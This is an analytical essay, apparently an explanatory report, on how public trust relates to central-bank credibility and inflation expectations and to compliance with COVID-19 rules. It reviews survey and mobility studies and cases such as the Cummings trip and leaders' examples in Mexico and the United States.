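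Central banks later examined what had gone wrong. ECB economists traced most of their forecasting errors to energy prices, which had risen far more than they had assumed. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. He reported in 2024 that its errors were similar to those of other central banks and outside forecasters, but that its software was badly outdated. He also recommended that the Bank pay more attention to what would happen if its main forecast proved wrong. In 2025 the Fed dropped its 2020 strategy of letting inflation run moderately above 2 per cent after a period below it.

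Energy prices explain the wrong inflation forecasts better in Europe than in the United States, where inflation had already reached 7 per cent in December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Because prices were rising at the same time, it is hard to know how much the forecasts themselves hurt trust. Ehrmann cites work by McMahon and Rholes in which a central bank's past errors lowered its credibility and good communication restored some of it.

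### Satisfaction with the Bank of England

Every quarter, the Bank of England asks people how satisfied they are with the way it sets interest rates to control inflation. Their answers measure something closer to specific support (approval of current performance) than to trust in the institution. This may be one reason satisfaction with the Bank fell so much further after 2021 than trust in the ECB did.

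Net satisfaction, calculated in the same way as net trust, was between 40 and 50 in the early 2000s, dropped to single figures after the financial crisis and then partly recovered. It averaged 23.9 points from 2009 to 2021 (Garriga, 2025, *Public Confidence in the Bank of England*). It was plus 28 in August 2018 (Bank of England, 2018), plus 25 in February 2021 and plus 18 that August (Bank of England, 2021). It turned negative for the first time in the second quarter of 2022. In 2023 it fell from minus 4 in February to minus 13 in May (Jobson, 2023, *Public dissatisfaction over Bank of England's grip on inflation*) and a record low of minus 21 in August (FXStreet, 2023, *BoE Survey*).

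By that August, inflation had been falling for most of a year from its peak of 11.1 per cent. But the Bank had raised its main interest rate to 5.25 per cent, and 40 per cent of people said lower rates would be best for the economy, the highest share since 2008. Some of the anger was probably about the rate rises. Mortgage payments cannot explain all of it, though, because Garriga found that satisfaction also dropped a lot among people who did not own a home.

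The recovery has been weak. *BoE Survey* (Mehta, 2024) reported plus 4 for August 2024. The Bank of England (2025) reported plus 6 for May 2025 and plus 2 for August, and the Bank of England (2026) reported plus 2 for February 2026 and minus 2 for May. The survey moved online in May 2020, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. Savanta replaced Ipsos as the research company for the August 2026 wave, so the series may have another break there.

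Garriga looked at nearly 225,000 individual answers from 2001 to 2023 and found a weaker link between satisfaction and inflation than a graph of the two suggests. She scored satisfaction from minus 2 (very dissatisfied) to plus 2 (very satisfied). Among people who answered in the same quarter, someone who thought prices had risen by 12 per cent would score just under half a point lower than someone who thought they had risen by 2 per cent.

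Both results can be true because averages hide the differences between people. Suppose inflation rises from 2 to 9 per cent, the satisfied share falls from 45 to 25 per cent, and the dissatisfied share rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Net satisfaction drops by 40 points, from plus 25 to minus 15. But one person in five was already dissatisfied when inflation was low, and one in four is still satisfied when it is high, so the inflation rate does not help much in predicting what any one person thinks.

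Garriga concludes that actual and perceived inflation explain about a quarter of the variation in satisfaction with the Bank. That may be too high, because her main models explain only 10 to 12 per cent, even with education, social class, housing and age included. Knowing how the Bank works was about as closely linked to satisfaction as perceived inflation was. But the link with knowledge was only half as strong in 2022 and 2023, which is a problem for central bankers who hope to win people over by explaining what they do.

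In the Netherlands, too, people's own finances mattered. Van der Cruijsen, de Haan and van Rooij (2023), in *The impact of high inflation on trust in national politics*, surveyed 2,464 people in the autumn of 2022. Those who thought supermarket prices had risen by more than 30 per cent were 23 percentage points less likely to trust the Dutch central bank than those who put the rise at 10 per cent or less. The gap in trust between people who found it very hard to make ends meet and those who found it very easy was 49 points. More than seven in ten respondents thought national politicians were responsible for preventing high inflation, while only slightly more than half named the ECB. People tended to have less trust in whichever institution they held responsible, so some of the trust lost through a central bank's mistake may be trust in the government.

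### Do people who trust the central bank expect inflation near its target?

Central banks rarely tell the public to do anything, but they want households and firms to believe that inflation will return to its target, such as 2 per cent. A worker who believes this will settle for a smaller pay rise, and a shopkeeper will raise prices by less, which makes the target easier to reach. Economists call expectations anchored when they stay near the target even while current inflation is high or low. Anchored expectations are the closest counterpart to compliance in monetary policy.

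In the ECB's survey, around 40 per cent of people with no trust in the bank expected prices to rise a lot over the next three years, compared with around 20 per cent of those with complete trust. The gap between the two groups' inflation forecasts widened when inflation was high. But people with complete trust also expected less unemployment and faster growth, so they may just be more optimistic. Expecting high inflation could also cause distrust rather than result from it.

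In a Dutch study by Christelis and colleagues, which Ehrmann reviews, trust lowered inflation expectations among people who expected high inflation, raised them among people who expected very low inflation, and made almost no difference to those already near the target. General optimism would not explain why trust raised anyone's forecast. Ehrmann also cites Niizeki, who found that a fall in trust in the Bank of Japan caused people to expect inflation further above its target.

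The evidence for individuals is fairly good, but it doesn't imply that a country's inflation expectations drift whenever its central bank becomes unpopular. In Britain, the same quarterly survey records both satisfaction with the Bank of England and the inflation rate people expect in five years' time.

| | Net satisfaction | Median expected inflation in five years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | −13 | 3.0 |
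| August 2023 | −21 | 2.9 |
| May 2024 | −4 | 3.1 |
| August 2024 | +4 | 3.2 |
| February 2026 | +2 | 3.7 |
| May 2026 | −2 | 3.9 |

Expectations were closest to the 2 per cent target when satisfaction with the Bank was at its record low, and furthest from it in May 2026, when satisfaction was much higher. Several years of rising prices, and then a new jump in energy costs during the war with Iran, may have led people to expect more inflation whatever they thought of the Bank. In a separate Citi and YouGov survey, described in Reuters' *Les anticipations d'inflation à long terme au Royaume-Uni*, longer-term expectations were 4.3 per cent in September 2026.

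Ehrmann argues that trust helped central banks bring inflation down more easily in the 2020s than in the 1970s and 1980s. British inflation fell from 11.1 per cent in October 2022 to 2 per cent in May 2024, while satisfaction with the Bank was at or near its worst. So if Ehrmann is right, this was not the kind of trust the British question measures. Many people may have been angry with the Bank but still believed it would get inflation under control, which is roughly what Easton meant by diffuse support.

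### The Federal Reserve and the fight over its independence

Americans also lost confidence in the Fed's leadership. In Gallup's polls, the share with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in Powell to do the right thing for the economy fell from 58 per cent in April 2020 to 36 per cent in April 2023. Confidence in other American institutions is low too. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup's average across institutions has been below 30 per cent for five years in a row, though this average has traditionally included banks but not the Fed.

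Political pressure on the Fed grew sharply in 2025. President Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied. She sued, and the Supreme Court left her in her post while the case continued. According to ČT24's *Vedení Fedu přebere Warsh. Provází ho podezření z podřízenosti Bílému domu*, Powell refused to cut rates as Trump wanted and then faced an investigation that he called a pretext.

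Kevin Warsh replaced Powell as Fed chair in May 2026. He had left the Fed in 2011 because he opposed its bond purchases, as The Spokesman-Review's *Warsh takes the Fed's helm as inflation climbs, consumer sentiment dives* reports. At the swearing-in, Trump said he wanted Warsh to be fully independent, and later that day told an audience that rates were coming down. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure had risen from 2.3 per cent in March 2025 to 3.5 per cent, according to Zawya's *Trump and Warsh's fates are now tied, for better or worse*.

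Vigna (2026), in *Trump, the Fed and the trust question*, argues that public trust is a bigger source of pressure on the Fed than the president, the courts or inflation. There is some European evidence that low trust encourages political interference. Ehrmann and Fratzscher found that national politicians were more likely to press the ECB for lower rates when the public trusted it less, especially if their own economy was growing slowly. Helmut Schmidt made the same calculation in 1974, shortly before becoming West German chancellor, when he warned his party's leaders in a confidential report that they could not use a public conflict with the central bank because public opinion would not be on their side.

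In the United States, the timing suggests that lost trust was not the main cause of political pressure on the Fed. Trump attacked the Fed in much the same way in 2018 and 2019, when inflation was close to 2 per cent, before the misjudgment of 2021. Such pressure is also common. In data on 118 central banks that Ehrmann reviews, Binder found that about 10 per cent came under political pressure in an average year of the 2010s, nearly always to loosen policy, and legal independence did not prevent it.

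Low public approval does not reliably lead to this kind of attack either. The Bank of England was deeply unpopular in 2023, but no British government tried to remove its officials or take back control of interest rates. Trump's demands also had little to do with the mistake that had damaged public confidence in the Fed, which was keeping rates too low for too long in 2021. He wanted lower rates. Lost trust may still have made the attacks less politically risky for him, because fewer voters were likely to defend Powell, but this is an inference from the European research.

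Political pressure can also lower trust. Priya Misra, a portfolio manager at J.P. Morgan Asset Management quoted by ČT24, said that Warsh was starting under a shadow of doubt because the president who chose him plainly wanted lower rates. Among the wider public, the effect probably depends on party. Kuang, Weber and Xie, also cited by Ehrmann, found that American consumers trust the Fed more when they think it is on their political side. A chair closely associated with Trump could therefore raise trust among Republicans and lower it among Democrats, and the national average might barely change.

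## Does trust make people comply with emergency rules?

British inflation fell while satisfaction with the Bank of England was at its lowest, but a central bank asks very little of households. In 2020 governments asked people to stop visiting relatives, close their businesses and, later, accept a new vaccine. The police couldn't check every home, so the rules worked only if most people followed them voluntarily. Trust should therefore have affected compliance with these rules, if it ever does.

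### Two opposite predictions

Few people can judge for themselves whether closing schools will slow a virus. Political scientists argue that people use trust as a shortcut, asking whether those giving the instructions are competent and mean well instead of studying the evidence. One German interviewee in *Motivations and Limits for COVID-19 Policy Compliance in Germany and Switzerland* said, "I just don't know any better", and added that doubting the rules would only take extra energy.

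Trust should matter most when a rule requires a large sacrifice and people can't see for themselves whether it will help. Staying at home for two months achieves little if everyone else goes out, so people need some confidence that the authorities can make it worthwhile.

The rival prediction is that trust makes people feel safe and go out more, while wary people stay at home. Weinberg (2020), in *Can political trust help to explain elite policy support and public behaviour*, suggests that people who habitually double-check what politicians say might also comply more in a crisis if scientists are prominent in the decisions and ignoring the rules looks dangerous.

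### What 67 studies found

Devine and colleagues searched two databases in August 2021, found 1,823 texts and kept 67. These contained 426 estimates based on nearly 1.5 million observations. The researchers converted each estimate into a correlation and averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

People with more political trust were slightly more likely to comply with the rules (a correlation of 0.11) and to view vaccination favourably or get vaccinated (0.10). They were also less likely to believe conspiracy theories about the pandemic (−0.23). Trust had no clear link with how serious people thought the virus was (0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero). So trust does not seem to make people feel safer in general, although it may have reassured them in some countries and alarmed them in those where ministers stressed the danger.

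The average for compliance is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.19. Individual estimates vary much more widely, and nearly all of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, including differences in whom people trust.

| | Correlation with compliance | Correlation with vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.12 | 0.07 |
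| Trust in public health authorities | 0.06* | 0.18 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

People may get vaccinated because they trust the health authorities, even if they don't trust the government. Boris Johnson overlooked this in January 2022, when he told the House of Commons that the public's willingness to get vaccinated was "the single biggest index" of trust in his government.

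Devine and colleagues recommend that health authorities lead vaccination campaigns and that trusted governments ask for compliance with other rules. The correlations alone don't justify this recommendation, because people who trust the health department might get vaccinated whoever announces the campaign. There is also some disagreement about which kind of trust predicts compliance. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, a survey of several societies, tested the hypothesis that trust in expert-run health institutions would predict mask-wearing and distancing better than trust in national leaders. The title indicates that the results supported this hypothesis, though "determines" is a strong word for a correlation between survey answers.

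The correlation between trust and compliance also varied by region, from 0.34 in North America to 0.15 in Europe and close to zero elsewhere. The correlation between trust and vaccination was similar in all the regions covered. About half of the estimates came from Europe and none from Africa, so the near-zero correlation elsewhere may partly reflect a shortage of studies. Saechang, Yu and Li (2021), in *Public Trust and Policy Compliance during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that Thais who trusted their government more were more likely to take protective measures in early 2020. Blair, Morse and Tsai found that Liberians who distrusted their government were less likely to comply with its rules during the earlier Ebola epidemic.

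Americans who trusted Donald Trump, US president during the first year of the pandemic, complied less, supported vaccination less and believed more conspiracy theories, whereas trust in other American institutions generally went with more compliance. This fits the idea of trust as a shortcut. People who trust a leader tend to follow that leader's message, and Trump often played down the virus. Their lower support for vaccination is more surprising, since his administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development.

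### How large is a correlation of 0.11?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other can account for. The square of 0.11 is about 0.01, so trust accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in compliance. Most of the studies had already adjusted for other characteristics, so the figure is more precisely 1 per cent of the variation those characteristics leave unexplained.

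A correlation of 0.11 between trust and compliance can mean a noticeable difference in behaviour across a population. Suppose half of a population complies, and we divide everyone into a more trusting half and a less trusting half. If the correlation between being in the more trusting half and complying is 0.11, about 55 per cent of the more trusting half comply, compared with about 45 per cent of the less trusting half.

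If 90 per cent of people comply overall, which is closer to what many reported in the first lockdowns, the same correlation implies compliance of about 93 per cent in the more trusting half and 87 per cent in the less trusting half. The gap shrinks to between 6 and 7 points, but rule-breakers are now about twice as common among the less trusting. They may matter a great deal in an epidemic, because each infection can lead to several more.

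Trust still poorly predicts whether any one person will comply. Even in the first example, nearly half of the less trusting people comply and nearly half of the more trusting people don't.

### Does the correlation reflect cause and effect?

Fear could also explain a link between trust and compliance in the spring of 2020. Dutch and Austrian data suggest that trust in government rose as people became more afraid of the virus, and frightened people also stay at home. Trusting people would then comply more even if trust had no effect. Political party could explain the link too, particularly in the United States, where it influenced both whom people trusted and whether they wore a mask. People who think the authorities treat them fairly may also be more likely to trust them and to comply.

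Researchers can adjust for fear if they have measured it, but some people may be afraid because they trusted the minister who told them the virus was dangerous. For them, trust leads to compliance partly through fear, so adjusting for fear removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. In a wider review of research on political trust, Devine found that estimates became smaller as studies included more control variables. This would be expected if other factors explain part of the link, but some of those studies may also have removed a real effect.

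Compliance may also increase trust. A woman who has followed the rules and not seen her mother for two months has some reason to persuade herself that they were sensible. Earlier research on Ebola suggests that effective government action against an outbreak also increased trust in the authorities. Devine and colleagues think it more plausible that trust raises compliance and vaccination than the reverse, and say they would be surprised if other factors explained the whole relationship. Their judgement is reasonable, but their data can't confirm it because almost all the studies were observational and relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour.

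### Trust and movement during the first lockdowns

In *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, Bargain and Aminjonov (2020) combined phone mobility data with survey answers about trust in politicians. The answers came from the 2016 European Social Survey, so neither the virus nor the lockdowns could have influenced them. For 233 regions in 19 countries, they calculated the share of people whose trust was above the national average. They then used a difference-in-differences comparison to see how movement changed in March 2020.

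Until the middle of the month, movement was much the same in more and less trusting regions. Once the lockdowns began, visits to shops, restaurants, places of leisure, workplaces and stations fell further in the more trusting regions. Trips to grocers and pharmacies, which most lockdowns allowed, showed no visible gap. If people in trusting regions had simply been more frightened, they would probably have cut those trips further too.

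The difference was small. When one region was one standard deviation more trusting than another, its visits fell by roughly 0.7 to 1 percentage point more, relative to their normal level. For example, if visits in an average region fell to 40 per cent of normal, they would fall to just over 39 per cent in the more trusting one. Bargain and Aminjonov express the same result as 1.8 to 2.6 per cent less mobility.

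Small differences in contact can add up when infections double every few days. The two economists estimated that one standard deviation more trust would have meant 4,435 fewer deaths in Europe by mid-April, when the total was about 90,000. They call the calculation purely indicative. It assumes that trust caused the change in movement and that this caused the whole change in the growth of deaths.

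The main weakness is that trusting regions may differ from others in ways that became important only when the lockdowns began. They may have had more office workers who could work from home, or more people with gardens. Bargain and Aminjonov allowed the response to lockdown to vary with a region's unemployment and population density, but not with the kind of work people did.

Abel Brodeur and colleagues also found that, after stay-at-home orders in the United States, movement fell more in high-trust counties than in low-trust ones. The difference was larger for trust in the press than for trust in government, science or medicine. If people were using trust as a shortcut, many may have been relying on the news organisations that reported the danger as well as the officials who gave the orders.

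Some of the mobility evidence also supports the idea that trust makes people less cautious, but this result depends on how countries are weighted. In one version of Bargain and Aminjonov's calculations, people in trusting regions moved about more than others when restrictions were mild, and less only when restrictions were strict. When the economists gave every country equal weight, trusting regions no longer showed more movement under mild restrictions, and they concluded that the earlier result was not a real effect.

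Chan, Brumpton and colleagues (2020), in *How confidence in health care systems affects mobility and compliance*, found that across 38 European countries, people began staying at home sooner in regions with low confidence in health care. But the increase levelled off earlier and then faded more than in high-confidence regions, which also reacted more strongly once governments ordered people to stay at home. Distrust may therefore make people cautious early, while trust may make them more responsive to government orders. Movement fell dramatically in regions with high trust in government and low confidence in health care, where people had both reasons to stay in.

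Trust in other people can have different effects again. *Coronagraben in Switzerland* compared Swiss cantons and found that movement fell 7 percentage points less during the lockdown where people had high trust in others. It attributes this to people expecting their fellow citizens to be careful, which made going out seem less risky. *Does social trust slow down or speed up the transmission of COVID-19?* found more movement in countries where people strongly trusted those close to them, although this link weakened during lockdowns. It found no significant link between movement and general trust in other people. Studies that treat all these attitudes as one kind of "trust" can therefore reach contradictory results without any of them being wrong.

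Trust in information may also affect when people are careful more than how careful they are on average. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* found that in some American states people moved about a lot when cases were low and much less when cases rose. It suggests that people who believe the official figures can be more or less careful as the danger changes, whereas people who don't believe them may stay cautious throughout. The comparison does not measure trust, so this is a hypothesis, but it shows why a high-trust population might comply with a new restriction and also go out more once the restriction ends.

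### Trust, infections and the timing of lockdowns

The best-known comparison between countries is a 2022 study in *The Lancet* by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, who examined infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. Countries where people trusted the government and each other more had fewer infections. The researchers calculated that, if these links were causal, the world would have had about 13 per cent fewer infections if trust in government had been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark, and about 40 per cent fewer if trust between people had been.

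These figures may reflect Denmark's other advantages as much as trust. It is a rich country with a capable civil service and sick pay that lets people stay at home when they are ill. Corruption and weak public services can make a government both less trusted and worse at controlling an epidemic. Infection rates also depend on things besides compliance, such as when the virus arrived and what rules the government chose.

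That choice of rules may itself depend on trust. Devine and colleagues cite *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) for evidence that governments with more trusting populations were slower to impose hard restrictions and relied on recommendations instead, which led to more deaths. A minister who expects people to follow advice has less reason to close restaurants early by law than one who expects them to ignore it. High trust could therefore improve compliance with each rule but also lead governments to impose fewer rules in the first weeks, when delay does the most harm.

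Besley and Dann (2023) take a more favourable view of the relationship in *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key*, arguing that trust and voluntary compliance strengthened European governments' ability to respond. Both accounts could be true, since a government can be better able to respond and still wait too long.

The evidence that trust delayed governments is also weak. Many of the countries that closed early were in eastern Europe, where trust was low, but their governments had also seen the news from Italy before they had many cases of their own. Bulgaria closed early and had few deaths in the spring of 2020, but it later had one of the highest death rates in Europe. Bargain and Aminjonov checked whether more trusting countries had milder rules and found no relationship, though they had only 19 countries. Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment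 Policies in Europe*, note that empirical studies have found that political science theories do little to explain how European democracies responded.

If trusting countries do rely more on advice, it is hard to judge compliance by comparing how much people move around in different countries. More traffic in a high-trust country might mean that people are ignoring the rules, or that there are hardly any rules. Comparisons between regions of the same country are therefore preferable, since people there mostly lived under the same national restrictions.

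### Does compliance drop when trust falls?

Almost all of this evidence compares people or places that trust more with others that trust less. But the warnings after 2008 and 2020 were that people who used to trust the authorities would lose that trust and then stop cooperating. A region where few people trust politicians may have been like that for generations, and its residents may have learned to rely on relatives instead of officials, or to ignore rules that nobody enforces. A region where trust falls to the same level after a bad year won't necessarily develop those habits.

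In the German panel, average trust across the nine institutions fell by roughly half a standard deviation between the first pandemic winter and the second. If the average correlation between trust and compliance were entirely causal and also applied to changes in trust, a fall of that size would reduce compliance by about 3 percentage points where half the population had been complying, and by about 2 points where 90 per cent had. By this estimate, an ordinary decline in trust would not make a country ungovernable in the next emergency, though larger falls, or falls concentrated among a few groups, could do more damage.

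Surveying the same people over time is better than comparing different people, but it does not rule out the possibility that fear affects both trust and compliance. Austrians who became less worried about the virus in 2020 also lost trust in their government. If they also began to ignore the rules, such a survey would show trust and compliance falling together, although both might have fallen because the danger seemed to have passed.

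Researchers can't directly assign people more or less trust, so experiments usually try to change it by giving information to randomly chosen participants. Suppose a study shows half of its participants a report that officials bought useless masks from a friend's company. Those participants will probably trust the government less and may also be less willing to wear a mask. But they may be less willing because the report convinced them that masks are useless, not because they trust the government less. Any study that uses an instrumental variable for trust faces the same objection, because the event that changes trust must affect compliance only through trust.

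Changing people's trust in government does not always change what they want from it. In survey experiments, Kyle Peyton used information about corruption to shift Americans' trust in government, but their support for redistribution barely changed. People already have opinions about redistribution because it has long been debated. Trust might matter more when people receive an unfamiliar instruction in an emergency and have little else to base a decision on.

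Sudden revelations, such as news that officials have broken their own rules, offer a more realistic test. In one of the clearest cases, Pakistanis learned in July 2011 that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news in propaganda against vaccines. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared vaccination rates among children born at different times in different districts. Rates fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support and people were presumably more receptive to the propaganda.

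The study cannot fully separate the effect of lost trust from that of the Taliban's campaign. Still, it is much closer to the situation commentators feared than a survey in which distrustful people report less compliance. The deception also concerned vaccination itself, so it gave parents a much stronger reason to refuse a vaccine than a general decline in trust in politicians would.

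## Do people stop complying when officials break their own rules?

When officials break their own rules, people may stop complying because they resent making sacrifices that those in power avoid, or because they conclude that the danger can't be very great. Unlike the CIA's fake vaccination drive in Pakistan, such a breach usually gives the public no reason to doubt the measure itself, since a lockdown slows a virus just as well if one adviser ignores it.

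### Dominic Cummings's trip to Durham

Dominic Cummings was Boris Johnson's chief adviser. On 27 March 2020, four days after Johnson told the country to stay at home, Cummings drove from London to his family's property in Durham with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. On 12 April the family also made a 60-mile round trip to the town of Barnard Castle. The *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* broke the story of the Durham trip on 22 May. Cummings defended himself on television three days later and kept his job. Other officials who broke the rules had apologised and resigned, including Scotland's chief medical officer in April.

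*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020), a letter to *The Lancet*, analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. Respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. In England, confidence began to fall on 22 May and fell most steeply on 25 May, the day of Cummings's television appearance.

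The researchers compared this fall in confidence with two other sets of answers. Scottish and Welsh respondents, who rated their own devolved governments, showed no similar drop. People also did not lose confidence in the health service's ability to cope or in their own access to food and medicine.

The comparison with Scotland and Wales is less conclusive than it looks, because Cummings did not work for either devolved government and voters angry at him had no reason to lose confidence in them. But it does make it unlikely that people everywhere were just tiring of whoever was in charge, and the answers about the health service make it unlikely that respondents had become gloomier about everything. Together with the timing, these results are strong evidence that the scandal reduced public confidence in the UK government.

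Confidence in England had not recovered by 17 June, but that was less than four weeks after the story broke, so it is weak evidence for the letter's claim that the consequences were lasting. The survey question was also about how well the government was handling the pandemic, so it measured specific support. Confidence in England had already dropped once earlier in May, after Johnson announced on 10 May that he would begin to ease the lockdown.

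### Did the scandal change what people did?

The letter's evidence on behaviour is weaker. People were already following the guidelines less closely before 22 May. Over the next three weeks, adherence fell more in England than in Scotland and Wales, and the gap grew. But England was lifting its restrictions sooner, so people there may have become less careful because their government had told them the worst was over. People in Scotland and Wales had also heard about Cummings. If the story made them less careful too, the gap between the nations would understate its effect.

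Phone data have the same problem. Imperial College London's *Mobile data shows high compliance with lockdown rules across the UK* found only a slight rise in movement between the start of the lockdown and 16 May. Calcea (2020), in *Has there been a “Cummings effect“ on lockdown compliance?*, reports that Apple Maps requests for driving directions rose from 55 per cent of their pre-pandemic level on 13 May to 72 per cent on 22 May. Most of that increase must have come before many people had heard about the trip. Visits to parks were at 236 per cent of their winter level by 25 May, but that was a very hot bank holiday.

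Some people said the scandal had influenced them. Calcea cites a De Montfort University survey of 1,201 people in which the share who admitted breaking rules because they disagreed with them rose from 4 to 9 per cent in a week. In a YouGov poll, one person in five reported breaking the rules more often than before, and about a third of rule-breakers mentioned Cummings as a reason. Some of them may have been sincere, but others may have wanted to see their friends anyway and used him as an excuse.

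Later lockdowns worked less well, as we would expect if the scandal did lasting damage to compliance. Guernsey Press' *Fewer people obeyed Covid rules as lockdown fatigue set in* (2021) describes a study that used phone data to track visits to other people's homes in England. These visits fell by 54.4 per cent in the first lockdown. In the third, which began in January 2021, they fell by only about 26 per cent, according to the CDRC, a British consumer data research centre. They then rose to 23 per cent above normal within two weeks in February, while the lockdown was still in force.

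The researchers suggest that people had grown tired of lockdowns, and that the February rise came from the news that the most vulnerable groups had been offered a vaccine. The later rules also allowed some visits that the first lockdown had banned, such as those between households in a support bubble. Cummings may have contributed to the decline, but these figures can't separate his influence from everything else that happened in those ten months.

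### Cynicism and anger

Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, asked directly about the Cummings scandal. They had been surveying just over 1,000 people in ten British cities since April, and the third survey ran from 2 to 4 June. Nearly everyone (96 per cent) had heard the story. Of these, 84 per cent thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68 per cent said they felt angry.

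In the same survey, 16 per cent of people agreed that it was acceptable to bend the rules when they needed to, but 61 per cent thought people in their local community did so, and 84 per cent thought people in power did. Those who approved of bending the rules kept their distance from others less often and were less willing to cooperate with contact tracing. This attitude predicted compliance at least as well as any other factor the researchers tested, and it was strongly linked to the belief that people in power bend the rules.

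However, people who were angry with Cummings were more likely to keep their distance and less likely to think that bending the rules was acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest that he may have become an "anti-role model", an example of how not to behave. A woman who missed her father's funeral because of the rules may be furious with Cummings because she believes in them.

The result is hard to interpret because people who took the rules most seriously were probably the most compliant before the scandal and also had the most reason to be angry about it. Similarly, someone who had been visiting friends since April might say, to feel better about it, that everyone bends the rules. The study followed the same people over time, but these results compare different people in June, so they don't show that the scandal made anyone more or less compliant. The researchers also call their data provisional.

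Compliance was still very high in early June. At least 90 per cent of people said they often or very often kept two metres away from friends, neighbours and other shoppers, and 84 per cent said they would probably give a contact tracer the details of everyone they had met. Respect for the law had not predicted compliance during the full lockdown, but it did by June. Jackson and colleagues think general attitudes like this may matter more once rules become complicated and less clear. If so, a scandal that makes people cynical about rules could do more harm while a government is easing a lockdown than at its start.

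### When supporters follow their leader

In Mexico, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador ignored the official advice. On 14 March 2020 the government announced that it would ask people to stay at home. He went on hugging and kissing supporters in crowds, and attended at least ten public events over the next three weeks. When journalists asked about the risk of infection, Hugo López-Gatell, the epidemiologist in charge of the government's response, replied that the president's strength was "moral in nature".

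In *Moral Force*, a 2020 working paper revised in 2024, Daverio-Occhini, Montoya-Aguirre and colleagues studied how his supporters responded. They used phone data from 56,744 electoral sections, which have about 1,800 inhabitants on average, to compare sections where he won an above-average share of the vote in 2018 with others in the same municipality. After the announcement, movement in the sections that supported him increased relative to the others. Metro stations in the parts of Mexico City that supported him also had about 8 per cent more passengers than would otherwise have been expected.

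The researchers compared whole municipalities and found a modest difference of 2.7 percentage points. Movement fell by 23.5 points where the president had less support and by about 21 points where he had more.

The estimates for illness and death are much larger but less reliable. The paper's abstract gives 22 per cent more cases and 30 per cent more deaths in municipalities that supported the president, while its results section gives about 38 and 21 per cent. Daverio-Occhini and colleagues also give 38 and 21 per cent in the abstract of another 2024 version. The paper converts the 38 per cent into more than 9,500 extra cases per 100,000 people in two months. This looks like a mistake in the units, because the comparison municipalities averaged only about 0.25 new cases a day per 100,000.

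Supporters of the president might have gone out more for other reasons, such as having jobs they couldn't do from home. The researchers therefore weighted the areas to make them similar in census characteristics and access to shops and hospitals. They also found a larger gap in places where more households had television, radio and internet access, as expected if people were responding to what they had seen him do. An earlier version of the study, *Moral Force* (2022), found that movement in the states he visited rose in the days after his public events. Both results support the idea that people followed his example, but neither rules out every other difference between the areas.

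Research on Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro openly dismissed the danger of the virus, found an effect in the same direction. Daverio-Occhini and colleagues cite a study by Ajzenman and colleagues in which social distancing fell by 1.5 percentage points in municipalities that supported him. This is smaller than the Mexican effect, but the difference could be due to chance.

Donald Trump went beyond setting a bad example by encouraging people to defy restrictions. On 17 April 2020 he posted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN" on Twitter, along with similar messages about Minnesota and Virginia. All three states had Democratic governors who had ordered people to stay at home. A day earlier, Trump had issued guidelines that let governors decide how to reopen their states.

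*Elite Cues and Noncompliance* (Dickson and Hobolt, 2024) used a difference-in-differences design to compare these states with others under similar orders. In Republican-majority counties, Meta's index of movement relative to normal levels rose by about 2.2 points, and the measure of people staying in one place all day fell by about 1 point. Democratic-majority counties showed no clear change. Arrests of white Americans for assault, disorderly conduct and vandalism also rose briefly, by about three a day in each state.

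The effect on movement, which Dickson and Hobolt call relatively small, peaked after four days and disappeared within a week. They think they may have underestimated it, because Republicans in other states saw the messages too. Movement in those states seems to have caught up with movement in the three states Trump had named, which would make the effect appear to end even if people in Michigan were still going out more.

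### Copying a leader is different from losing trust

The Mexican, Brazilian and American studies are poor evidence that falling trust reduces compliance, because the people who complied less were probably those who trusted the leader most. An admirer of López Obrador who sees him embracing strangers might trust his example, conclude that the virus can't be very dangerous, and go out. Cummings's trip could instead reduce compliance by lowering trust. Someone in Britain who has stayed away from his dying mother might learn about the trip, decide that the government no longer deserves his obedience, and start going out.

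These two reactions should appear in different groups. If people are copying a leader, compliance should fall mainly among supporters, as it did in the United States, and the leader's popularity need not fall. López Obrador's approval rating stayed at around 60 per cent throughout his presidency. If people are losing trust, surveys should show confidence falling before compliance does, and not only among the rule-breaker's admirers. Confidence did fall in England, but the evidence that this changed behaviour is weak. Few people there are likely to have copied Cummings out of admiration, since most thought he was wrong.

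Winning back trust might help with the man in Leeds, but it would do nothing for the woman in Oaxaca. A campaign to make the president more popular could even reduce compliance unless he also changed his behaviour. His example could still have reduced people's trust in the health ministry, but the Mexican study measured only votes and movement, so it can't show whether that happened.

Where both reactions occur, they shift the average link between trust and compliance in opposite directions, which may be one reason the link is so weak.

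### The Downing Street parties and the Covid-19 Inquiry

In November 2021, newspapers began reporting that Downing Street staff had held parties while the rules banned most social gatherings. The police later fined several dozen people, including Johnson. According to the BBC, almost half of respondents polled at the time said they were unlikely to follow restrictions at Christmas because of what had gone on in Downing Street.

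That poll recorded what people said they would do under possible restrictions. England did not limit private gatherings that Christmas, so their answers cannot be checked against what they did. In the same weeks, people came forward for booster vaccinations in record numbers. The rapid spread of the new Omicron variant gave them good reason to, but their anger with the government evidently did not stop them from accepting its vaccines.

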